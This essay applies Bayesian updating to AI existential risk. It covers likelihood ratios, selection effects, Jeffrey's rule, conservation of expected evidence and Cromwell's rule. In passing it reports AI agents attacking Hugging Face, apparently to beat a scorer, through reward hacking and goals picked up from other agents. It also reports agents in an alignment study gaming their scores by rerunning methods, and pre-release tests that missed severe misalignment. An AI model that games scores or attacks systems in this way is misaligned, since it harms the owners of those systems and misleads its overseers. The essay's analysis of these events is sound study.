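More reassuring evidence came in August 2026 from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They kept improving their methods for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results on several public tests, and the researchers kept one more test hidden from the agents.

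For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the leading method beat the original model on the unseen test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

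Someone who expects safety would have predicted this success. Many pessimists would have predicted it too, because most of the models were small and every failure was one that researchers already knew how to measure. They fear failures that nobody knows how to measure, in much more capable systems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark for a failure, the agents have nothing to improve. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

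If such a pessimist would have given the result an 80% chance and an optimist 90%, the likelihood ratio is 0.89, and a 10% credence falls to 9%. The study should matter more to someone who was pessimistic because they believed training only teaches a model to pass the particular tests used in training. If that person gave the result a 30% chance under H and 90% under not-H, their 10% should fall to 3.6%.

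One experiment came closer to testing whether a weaker system can align a stronger one, which is the pessimists' main worry. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, so the result is weak evidence about systems far more capable than their supervisors.

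The weight of a good test score also depends on how often a dangerous model would get one. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that its pre-release tests had given no sign of misalignment that severe. If a safe model passes a set of tests 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 76% of the time, a pass only multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.8.

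In a discussion started by genericmodel, a commenter pointed to a broader kind of reassuring evidence, that what models learn in training has carried over fairly well to new situations. The commenter counted this as about one bit of evidence, which changes the odds by a factor of 2, and still called the situation "unreasonably dangerous".

### Dependent evidence

A person who has judged two pieces of evidence separately will be tempted to multiply the two ratios. Heckerman (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, gives the correct rule:

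ratio for E₁ and E₂ together = ratio for E₁ × ratio for E₂ given E₁

The last factor compares how probable the second piece of evidence is under each hypothesis once the first is known. It equals the ratio for E₂ alone if the two pieces are independent under both H and not-H. Otherwise, multiplying the separate ratios can count the same information twice.

METR and OpenAI published their reports on the Hugging Face attack on the same day, and OpenAI's drew partly on the METR investigation. If the attack has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, someone who reads both reports should multiply their odds by about 1.5, not 2.25. The second report is useful mainly because it confirms or corrects details in the first.

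The same mistake would make the alignment study look like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose fixing one kind of misbehaviour has a ratio of 0.8. If the ten successes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give 0.11, which would lower a 10% credence to 1.2%. But the same kind of agent produced all ten, working in the same way on similar small models. If the first success made the other nine almost certain under both hypotheses, the ratio for all ten would still be about 0.8, and the credence would fall only to 8.2%. The correct ratio is probably somewhere in between, since power-seeking and hallucination are different enough that fixing one doesn't guarantee fixing the other.

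### Selected reports

The public learns about AI systems from what somebody chooses to publish, and that choice can make a published result much weaker evidence. Suppose a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 50%. A pass on a randomly chosen test then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of safety. If the company instead runs 20 independent tests and publishes only one that the model passed, the ratio falls to about 1, because even a dangerous model would almost certainly pass at least one of the 20.

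Chen and colleagues warn of a mild version of this problem in their comparison of the agents with human researchers. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The held-out test is a better guide because the agents couldn't use it to choose their methods. Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the study's reported results came from those attempts.

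Selection also affects bad news. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, accuses OpenAI of disclosing problems only when third parties force it to. If that is right, a few months without disclosures are weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because OpenAI would have stayed silent either way. But dramatic behaviour also gets more attention than uneventful behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, while Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the message board. Their examples show that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do.

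A person can allow for selection by asking how probable it was under each hypothesis that they would hear about the event, rather than how probable the event itself was.

### Judging the evidence under only one hypothesis

In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested three lessons from the Hugging Face attack. The attack came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which is a reason to worry more. A Chinese AI model seemed to have defended Hugging Face well, and nobody seemed to have been harmed, which are reasons to worry less. He called the net effect "indeterminate" and complained that few people were paying attention to the two reassuring points.

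In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rejects both arguments. He says the Chinese model only analysed the records after the attack had succeeded and failed to identify the culprit, so it didn't defend anything. He compares the argument from the lack of harm to a patient with early cancer who concludes from a mild cough that the disease isn't serious. We would expect a harmless first incident if the danger is small, but also if it is real and growing.

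Cowen considered how well the lack of harm fits safety, but not how well it fits danger. If, given that the attack happened, the chance that nobody would be hurt was 95% under not-H and 90% under H, the ratio is about 0.95. That would lower a 10% credence to 9.5%. So Cowen is right that the lack of harm lowers the probability, but the effect is tiny.

Hanania offers a reason to give more weight to the absence of deaths from AI so far. The dangers of risky technologies usually appear early, as when people died soon after the first cars, trains and aeroplanes came into use. If AI followed that pattern, years without deaths would be some evidence against existential risk. But the pattern fits a danger present from the start better than one that appears only when systems become much more capable.

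Worried people make the opposite mistake when they say that an incident is exactly what they predicted. They may be right, but that gives them only the top half of the ratio, which is how likely the incident was if their view is correct. They also need the bottom half, which is how likely it was if their view is wrong.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

H and not-H each cover many futures, so the probability of the evidence under either one is an average over its futures, weighted by how probable each is. Comparing one vivid story of disaster with one vivid story of safety leaves out most of these futures, including those nobody has described yet.

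The omission can produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to AI agents having hidden hostile goals and 50% to their being passive tools that do what they are told, which leaves nothing for other explanations. They then observe something that had a 1% chance under the first explanation and a 0.1% chance under the second. The ratio is 10, so they become 91% confident in hostile goals, even though the observation was unlikely under that explanation too.

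A third explanation is that the agents want high scores, rarely give up, and pick up goals from one another. If this explanation has a prior of only 2%, the other two have 49% each, and it made the observation 50% likely, the update raises its probability to 65% and lowers that of hostile goals to 32%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did identify persistence, reward hacking and the adoption of other agents' goals among the causes of the July attack. Someone who considered only hostile minds and obedient tools in June would have given this explanation no probability.

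Many Bayesians therefore keep some probability for "something else". This prevents them from becoming too sure of the hypotheses they have, but it doesn't let them calculate an update, since nobody can say how probable the evidence is under an unstated hypothesis. Conditionalisation also doesn't determine what prior a new hypothesis deserves, because it only moves probability between hypotheses a person is already considering. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. One common proposal is to take the new hypothesis's probability out of "something else" and leave the ratios between the older hypotheses unchanged.

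If the evidence was improbable under every hypothesis on the list, the correct hypothesis may be missing. That is a reason to look for another hypothesis before updating, even when the evidence was much more probable under one listed hypothesis than under another.

### Jeffrey's rule

Conditionalisation assumes that the person is certain of what they have learned. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides it into two stages: first the probability of the evidence rises to 1, and then the probabilities of other claims change to match. But people often learn something without becoming certain of it, as when they look at a piece of cloth in dim light and think it is probably green. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to such cases:

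new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not-E) × (1 − q)

Here q is the person's new credence in the evidence E. If q is 1, the second term is zero and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalisation.

The motive for the July attack is a good example. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Let E be the claim that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to beat the test. Suppose a reader's probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if E is true and 20% if the agents had some other main purpose, such as gaining access for later use. Before seeing the report, the reader gives E a 50% chance, so their probability of catastrophe is 15%. After reading it, they give E an 80% chance, so their probability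 of catastrophe falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%. If they had treated the report's conclusion as certain, it would have fallen to 10%.

The rule works only if the report changes the reader's probability of catastrophe solely by changing their probability of E. If the reader also learned from it, say, that OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings, they would have to revise the 10% and 20%.

Jeffrey's rule takes the 80% as an input, and the order of reports can matter. If one report leaves the reader 80% sure of E and a later one leaves them 60% sure, they finish at 60%, but they would finish at 80% if the two figures came in the opposite order. Treating the report itself as the evidence is often easier, since the reader can be certain of what it says. In this example, a report four times as probable if E is true as if E is false would raise the probability of E from 50% to 80% and produce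 the same 12%. The reader then has to judge how reliable the investigators are, which is a more natural question than how sure to be of E after reading the report.

### Other people's estimates

A forecaster's opinion can be evidence too, but its likelihood ratio is hard to judge. One forum author published his p(doom) as 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026. He used a list of 11 reassuring claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira. All 11 must be false for catastrophe to happen, so he multiplied his probabilities that they are false.

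In 2025 he thought this was far too high and cut it to 3.38%, using what he called Bayes factors for three considerations: earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave low estimates, and AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed. Together these factors divided his odds by about 17.

He now thinks that was a mistake. Developers and officials might keep quiet about a real danger because of competition or fear for their careers, so their silence was likely whether or not the danger was real. Its ratio should have been close to 1. He also drops the argument from failed prophecies, since any living observer would see that humanity had survived so far. He doesn't know how to find a ratio for the superforecasters' low figure. He would have to judge how likely they were to give it if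 catastrophe were coming, and he suspects that they underestimate AI.

He therefore takes a weighted average instead. The superforecasters' median probability that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. He gives their figure a weight of 60% and his own a weight of 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. The choice of average matters even more, since averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. Using Bayes' theorem to choose between the methods requires a view of how forecasters' estimates relate to the truth, and nobody has the record of past catastrophes needed to learn this. The two figures also describe somewhat different events, because a disaster that kills 10% of humanity need not be existential.

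If the superforecasters have read the same reports as he has, their low estimate gives him little new information about AI, though it may still show that he has reasoned badly from the information he had. The median of many forecasters who share sources and habits of thought is weaker evidence than the median of the same number of independent forecasters.

His all-things-considered estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, and he says most of the increase came from changing his method. The estimate from his own model rose from 37.5% to 42.22%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for a year of evidence that included the Hugging Face attack.

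## How much future changes of mind can be predicted

If the forum author had known in 2025 that his estimate would be higher a year later, he should have raised it straight away. People can expect to change their minds about AI risk, and can often say in which direction, but the rules of probability limit how far they can expect to move. Anyone who dismisses the risk today but would not be astonished to be worried about it in five years may be exceeding that limit.

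### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let E be something that a person may or may not observe next year. By the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

A person who conditionalises will have credence P(H | E) next year if they observe E, and P(H | not-E) if they do not. By the law of total probability, today's credence P(H) is the average of these two credences, weighted by the probabilities the person now gives to E and not-E.

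This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. Nesov, Ruby and colleagues write in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that someone who will probably see weak evidence for a claim must also allow a small chance of seeing strong evidence against it, so that the two balance.

People break the rule when they count every possible outcome as evidence for the same conclusion. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that courts did this. They took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. Someone makes the same mistake if they become more worried when an AI misbehaves and also more worried when it behaves well, because they assume it must be hiding something.

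The counter-evidence may be just the absence of an observation. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that the alternative to observing something is not observing it, which is different from observing its opposite. If an attempted AI takeover next year would be strong evidence of danger, a year without one must be evidence of safety, though perhaps very weak evidence.

The rule also applies to arguments. A person about to read a book by a skilled pessimist already knows that it will sound convincing. They should become more worried only if the case is stronger than they expected, and less worried if it is weaker, even if most of the book's points favour pessimism.

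### Predicting the direction

A rational person can sometimes predict which way their credence will move. Carlsmith gives an example in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. But it can rise by only one point, to 100%, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. The average change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

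In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) uses the same reasoning to explain why estimates on forecasting websites often drift steadily one way. In January 2022, forecasters on one such site, Metaculus, gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Anyone who agreed with them should have thought the next piece of news would probably favour Macron. If good news would have raised their estimate to 63% and bad news would have lowered it to 54%, they must have given good news a two-in-three chance, because 2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54% = 60%.

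A forecast with a deadline also changes as the time left shrinks. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.5% a year, the probability of one by 2100 falls from 31.0% in 2026 to 30.6% after one year without a catastrophe, and it keeps falling each year that none occurs.

Lewis was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had written that a better Bayesian's beliefs change at random, while other people's change in directions the Bayesian can predict. A credence is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount only in special cases, such as when it is 50%.

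### GPT-6, and how Carlsmith revised his estimate

In 2023 GPT-6 was only a hypothetical successor to GPT-4. Carlsmith imagines someone who gave it an 80% chance of being "scary smart", whatever that meant to them. If it was, they would give a 50% probability to existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and if it wasn't, 10%. Their credence before seeing GPT-6 should therefore have been:

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

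They had an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, and these balance.

Carlsmith worries that people don't adjust their probabilities now for changes of mind they can foresee, because a distant danger doesn't frighten them. Suppose that in 2023 someone thought GPT-6 had an 80% chance of being scary smart, and put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their overall probability would be 18%. Then GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, and after using it they are alarmed and jump to 50%. If they could have foreseen that reaction and thought it reasonable, they should have used 50% instead of 20% in 2023, which would have made their overall probability 42%.

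A bookmaker could profit from the mistake if bets on catastrophe could pay out. Because the person expects to be at 20%, they agree to sell the bookmaker a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. When GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they think the ticket is worth $50, so the bookmaker can sell it back to them at that price and keep $20 whether or not a catastrophe happens.

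Carlsmith decided that he had made this mistake. His *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gave a "highly-unstable" 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability of sufficiently advanced, agentic AI by then. The 5% covered only catastrophes involving such systems, so it implied a risk of 5 ÷ 65, or about 8%, if people built them. He would then be about 92% confident, on seeing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, that they wouldn't cause a catastrophe. When he imagined seeing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

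He raised his estimate to over 10% about a year after the report, according to *power seeking ai and existential risk*, which summarizes the report. If he still thought there was a 65% chance of such systems being built, an overall risk of 10% implies a risk of about 15% once they exist.

### When a low estimate should rise

Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, because they think we will probably survive and the evidence should tend to favour the truth. Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself whether he expected to become less worried when he put the probability of catastrophe at 5%.

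But there are exceptions, and he takes one from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A woman is in a boat on a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is now 80% × 10%, or 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She has an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise her risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. So she will probably become more worried about dying, even though she will probably survive.

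On average, the evidence still moves her towards the truth. In the futures where she survives, she sees no sign about 78% of the time, so her credence after the first mile averages 7.8%, down from 8%.

A person's view of AI can have the same structure. They may think that human-level AI will likely arrive by 2070 and would carry a small risk of existential catastrophe, and expect no good evidence about the size of that risk until late. As AI keeps improving, the chance of a stall, which had reassured them, falls and their credence in catastrophe rises. But this can raise their credence only as far as the risk they assign if human-level AI arrives. The woman in the boat can likewise go from 8% to 10% because she sees no sign. If she reaches 50%, she must have learned something else, or her original 10% for a big waterfall did not express what she believed.

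### The bound on future credence

Suppose a person's credence is p, and r is the chance that it will ever reach some higher level q. Imagine that they write down their credence the first time it reaches q, or at the end if it never does. The average of what they might write down must be p. The futures in which they reach q contribute at least r × q to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So r × q is at most p, which gives:

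r ≤ p ÷ q

No one should think their credence in an existential catastrophe from AI is more than 50% likely to ever double, or more than 10% likely to ever grow tenfold. For credences close to 100%, we apply the same limits to the probability of survival.

| Credence in catastrophe now | Later credence | Highest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% or more | 50% |
| 1% | 10% or more | 10% |
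| 0.00002% | 0.2% or more | 0.01% |
| 0.00002% | 1% or more | 0.002% |
| 99.99% | 99% or less | 1% |
| 99.99% | 50% or less | 0.02% |

The figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report. He multiplied his own credences in the six premises, including 0.1% for the claim that it would be much harder to build systems that do not seek power. If he ever raised that credence to 10% and left the others unchanged, the product would grow a hundredfold. He should think the chance of the product growing that much is at most 1%.

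Carlsmith imagines a sceptic with this number who tries an impressive GPT-6 and feels that the risk might be 1%. If the model's ability caused the change, the sceptic should have given such a capable model less than a one in 50,000 chance beforehand. If the sceptic had thought such a model more likely than not, seeing it could not even double their credence in the risk.

Waiting for respectable evidence leads to the same problem. Suppose someone keeps their credence below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for AI risk. If they think there is a 10% chance that one will, and that they would then raise their credence above 1%, their credence should already be above 0.1%.

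Carlsmith reports that Thorstad later called his own figure "too generous" and doubted that anyone is in a position to estimate AI risk sensibly. The doubt is a better defence than the lower number, because the bound applies to someone who would bet at one in five million, and a person who gave the figure only because they were asked may not be willing to. Thorstad remains unpersuaded, and argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that nobody has established that AI systems would seek power in a strong enough sense to threaten humanity. Staying unpersuaded is what we would expect from someone whose probability really was one in five million, but also from someone who paid no attention to the evidence.

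The same reasoning applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that anything will ever bring them down to 99%. So they must think it very unlikely that a breakthrough in safety research or an international agreement will make them even that hopeful.

### How often the number should move

Conservation of expected evidence also determines how much a credence should move in total, on average. If each change averages zero whatever came before, the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the final answer. The final answer is 1 or 0, so its variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the starting credence.

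Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, applies this to someone at 50%. The variance of the final answer is 0.25, and a change of one percentage point contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so it would take an average of 2,500 such changes to reach certainty. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would be four or five changes a week. Someone at 10% would need an average of 900 changes. Kwa accepts that the evidence will arrive in larger lumps, but still thinks that a person who follows AI closely might reasonably have many weeks in which they move by a point.

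A commenter, Lawrence, replied that this depends on how the evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe at a random time in the next ten years and expects no warning. Their credence should fall by roughly a tenth of a percentage point each week without a catastrophe, and would move by more than one point only if the catastrophe happened. Kwa and Lawrence eventually agreed that some reasonable models imply frequent one-point changes and others do not, though Kwa thinks Lawrence's case is unusual.

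We can use total movement to recognise changes that can't be responses to evidence. Each of Carlsmith's swings between 1% and 10% with his mood added 0.0081 to his total. Someone at 5% can expect a total of only 0.0475 before they learn the answer, which is fewer than six such swings, so a person who swings like that every month is not learning something new each time.

Grace has suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which considerations they happen to remember. If so, the average of a person's estimates over several weeks may measure their credence better than any single day's estimate, and the rule may apply to that average instead.

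### Trust in one's later judgement

The argument that people should worry now if they expect to worry later holds only if their later judgement will be at least as good as their present one. A man with a phobia of flying knows that once he is on board he will think a crash much more likely. He should not raise his estimate today, because he knows the fear will mislead him.

Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether to trust a future self's view, but he generally trusts his own future self, who will have seen more of what AI can do. He adds that people who would treat their future self's fear as informed must treat its calm the same way, and can't dismiss it as habit. Trusting the future self seems reasonable when that self has used the systems and read the incident reports, but less so when the change comes from a frightening demonstration of something the person already knew AI could do.

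The derivation also assumes that people know what evidence they have received. Some philosophers, called externalists, think a person can have evidence without being in a position to know that they have it. *Updating for Externalists* discusses the troubling consequence that externalists who conditionalise can design experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in a claim, whether or not it is true. The paper concludes that externalists should replace conditionalisation with another rule.

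Ordinary inattention can have a similar effect. Suppose a man's friends send him every alarming story about AI and none of the reassuring ones. He raises his credence a little after each story but doesn't notice the days when none arrives, so he never lowers it. To satisfy the rule, he would have to treat a day without alarming news as mild evidence of safety.

The rule allows for large, surprising changes of mind. Someone could expect their probability of existential catastrophe from AI to average 10% after seeing a scary smart GPT-6, and still allow a 5% chance that what they saw would raise it to 99%. People who were surprised by the speed of AI progress, as many forecasters were, may have had good reason to change their minds sharply.

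An old estimate is also a poor reason to resist a new one. Someone who once put the risk at 0.00002% should have given themselves at most a one in a million chance of ever finding 20% convincing. If they now do, it is far more likely that they chose the first number badly, without thinking about what might change it, than that 20% is too high. Carlsmith advises them to say "oops" and adopt the better estimate.

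He illustrates this with a person who is pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later change it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the bound, the chance of such a change was at most one in ten billion, yet nothing extraordinary has happened. The person had no settled credence and was just making up a very small number. Someone who gives a tiny probability of AI catastrophe without much thought may be doing the same.

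### What actual revisions can show

Carlsmith's increase from 5% to over 10% does not show that he broke the rule, since a rational person at 5% could have given such an increase a chance of nearly 50%. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether new evidence justified the increase. Carlsmith thinks it may have, but also that he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

The changes in the forum author's estimates between 2025 and 2026 are also hard to judge. He could have given the small rise in his own model's figure a probability of up to 89%, but the jump in his all-things-considered estimate a probability of at most 19%. However, most of that jump came from his change of method, and the bound applies only to changes that come from evidence.

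Larger increases are more suspicious. Someone who went from 1% to 50% should have given that rise at most a 2% chance beforehand. Unless they can name evidence that was that surprising, they probably started too low or overreacted later.

If most people who published estimates in 2023 have since raised them, that doesn't show that they broke the rule by being slow to accept what was coming. They have been reading the same news, so one surprising development could have moved all of them together. Some may also have been right to expect an increase, like the woman on the river. And people who have changed their minds a lot may be more likely to write about it.

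A trend towards someone's view doesn't prove that they were a better forecaster. Lewis describes ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening. The consensus gives each one 90%, while one overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those the consensus moves towards the forecaster, who appears to have been ahead of everyone else. But the forecaster's error on the tenth outweighs what they gained on the other nine. Lewis thinks we need a record over many questions to tell slow updating from good forecasting.

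We could learn more if people recorded in advance how their probabilities would depend on future events. Someone might write today that their probability of existential catastrophe from AI will be 15% if AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of 2028 and 4% if they aren't, along with how likely they think each outcome is. In 2029 we could compare their actual probability with the one they predicted. If it were 40%, they would have to explain what else they had learned or admit that they had misjudged how they would react.

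## Why the number should not be 0 or 1

If a person's credence in an AI catastrophe is p, the probability they assign to it ever rising to a higher level q should be at most p ÷ q. When p is 0, this bound is 0 for every q, so they must be sure that nothing they learn will ever raise their credence. Someone with a credence of 1 must likewise be sure that nothing will ever lower it. Most Bayesians therefore advise against both numbers, with a few exceptions.

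### The proof

Let H be a claim with P(H) = 0, and let E be any evidence with a probability above 0. "H and E" can't be more probable than H alone, so P(H and E) is also 0. After learning E, the credence in H is:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) ÷ P(E) = 0 ÷ P(E) = 0

If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and stays 0 by the same argument, so P(H) stays at 1. The next update starts from the same 0 or 1, so further evidence can't change it either.

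Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one coin with heads on both sides. He picks one and tosses three heads in a row. An observer who thought he was equally likely to pick any of the three coins started with a credence of 1/3 that he had the two-headed one. A fair coin lands heads three times in a row only one time in eight, so the observer's credence rises to 80%. After ten heads, it would be 99.8%. A second observer, who was certain from the start that the stranger would use a fair coin, would still give the two-headed coin a probability of 0 after a thousand heads and would have to attribute them all to luck.

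### Log odds

To express a probability as log odds in decibels, we take the base-10 logarithm of the odds and multiply it by ten.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −40 decibels |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −20 decibels |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 decibels |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 20 decibels |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 40 decibels |
| 1 | infinite | plus infinity |

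Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* gives the example of a claim that starts at a probability of 0.01%, or about −40 decibels. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 20 decibels, which raises the claim to −20 decibels, or about 1%.

Evidence with a finite, nonzero likelihood ratio adds or subtracts a finite number of decibels. If this person keeps finding equally strong evidence, they will pass 50%, 99% and 99.99% but never reach 1, because a probability of 1 is infinitely many decibels and no finite number of finite steps adds up to infinity. Someone who starts at a probability of 0, which is minus infinity decibels, can't leave it for the same reason.

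Log odds also show how much evidence extreme confidence requires. Going from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.02 decibels of evidence, while going from 0.9999 to 0.99999, a much smaller change in probability, takes 10 decibels, or a likelihood ratio of 10.

Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 shouldn't count as probabilities, just as infinity isn't a real number. He admits that mathematicians would then have to rederive the theorems that rely on the probabilities of all outcomes adding up to 1. That seems like a lot of work for a change of scale that can't show whether certainty is ever justified. It is simpler to keep 0 and 1 in the mathematics and be very reluctant to use them.

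### Cromwell's rule

The British statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice against using probabilities of 0 or 1. The name refers to a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, in which he begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley said that we should leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, even if it is only one in a million. Otherwise, he said, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change our minds.

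Someone who gives a cheese moon a probability of one in a million can still be persuaded by evidence. That probability is −60 decibels. If the samples are a billion times as probable on a cheese moon as on a rocky one, they add 90 decibels, which brings the total to 30 decibels, or 99.9%.

Forecasters graded with the logarithmic scoring rule have another reason to avoid 0 and 1. The rule gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability they assigned to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.69 if q is 50%, 4.6 if it is 1%, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. If q is 0, the penalty is infinite, so a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 makes a forecaster's average penalty infinite, however good their other forecasts were.

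Raising a correct forecast from 99% to 100% reduces a forecaster's penalty by only 0.01. If a forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance but publishes 0, their expected penalty, by their own estimate, is infinite. It would have been 0.056 if they had published 1%.

Some scoring rules give only a finite penalty for being certain and wrong. The Brier rule uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the penalty is 1 for a wrong forecast of 0% or 100% and 0.98 for a wrong forecast of 99%. The logarithmic rule's infinite penalty is a good reason to avoid certainty only for someone who already accepts that rule.

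### Exceptions

Conditionalisation assigns a probability of 1 to whatever a person learns, and by the proof above, no later evidence of positive probability can lower it. Someone who may have been misinformed can avoid assigning a probability of 1 by using Jeffrey's rule.

A hypothesis also falls to 0 if it ruled out something that a person has observed. A single tail refutes the hypothesis that a coin has two heads. Similarly, "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2025" was incompatible with anyone being alive in 2026, so its probability is now 0. Our survival doesn't refute "AI will kill everyone by 2100", because it only rules out earlier extinction. Nor does it refute the claim that AI permanently disempowered humanity by 2025, since people could have lost control without noticing. That claim is very implausible, but we need evidence against it other than our survival.

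Lindley exempted statements that are true or false by logic alone, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The axioms of probability require this exemption, because they give every logical truth a probability of 1, however hard it is to prove. But people make mistakes in arithmetic, and a stricter version of Cromwell's rule covers logic and mathematics too. Under that version, someone who has multiplied Carlsmith's six credences by hand should allow some chance that the product is wrong.

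The last exception involves continuous quantities. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and asks how likely its exact centre is to land on the vertical line that divides the board in half. A strip around that line with 1/100 of the board's width has a probability of 1/100, and the line is only part of the strip, so its probability can't be higher than 1/100. The same reasoning works for 1/1,000 and every smaller fraction, so the only ordinary number that the line's probability can be is 0, even though the dart could land there.

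On a continuum, an event with probability 0 can happen. Pruss (2012), in *Certainty and probability*, gives the example of a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. The probability that it is not 2 is 1, and so is the probability that it is not exactly 1/2, but only the first is certain.

### The dispute over regularity

Regularity is the principle that a rational person gives probability 0 only to what they regard as impossible. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, largely because of cases like the dart.

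The philosopher David Lewis defended regularity in 1980 with two arguments. First, a person should be able to learn anything that might be true, but the usual formula for updating on B, P(A | B), divides by P(B), so it is undefined if P(B) is 0. Second, someone who started with a 0 for something possible "would stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. Brian Skyrms added an argument about betting. If your credence in a claim is 0, you should consider $0 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. But if you sell the ticket for $0, you might lose a dollar and can't gain anything.

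Lewis and Skyrms proposed handling the dart example by giving the line an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The logician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that mathematicians can use such numbers consistently.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that infinitesimals don't solve the problem. Let x be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss, forever. The tosses from the second one onwards are another endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. But for the whole series to be heads, the first toss must land heads too, so x must equal half of x, which is true only if x is 0. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* similarly concludes that, if regularity holds, moving or rotating a set of outcomes in space can change its probability.

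Williamson also used the point about stubbornness, but as a reason to reject the Bayesian picture rather than to accept regularity. Hájek (2012), in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, keeps the probability axioms and rejects regularity, partly because he thinks it conflicts with how Bayesians use probabilities to choose actions.

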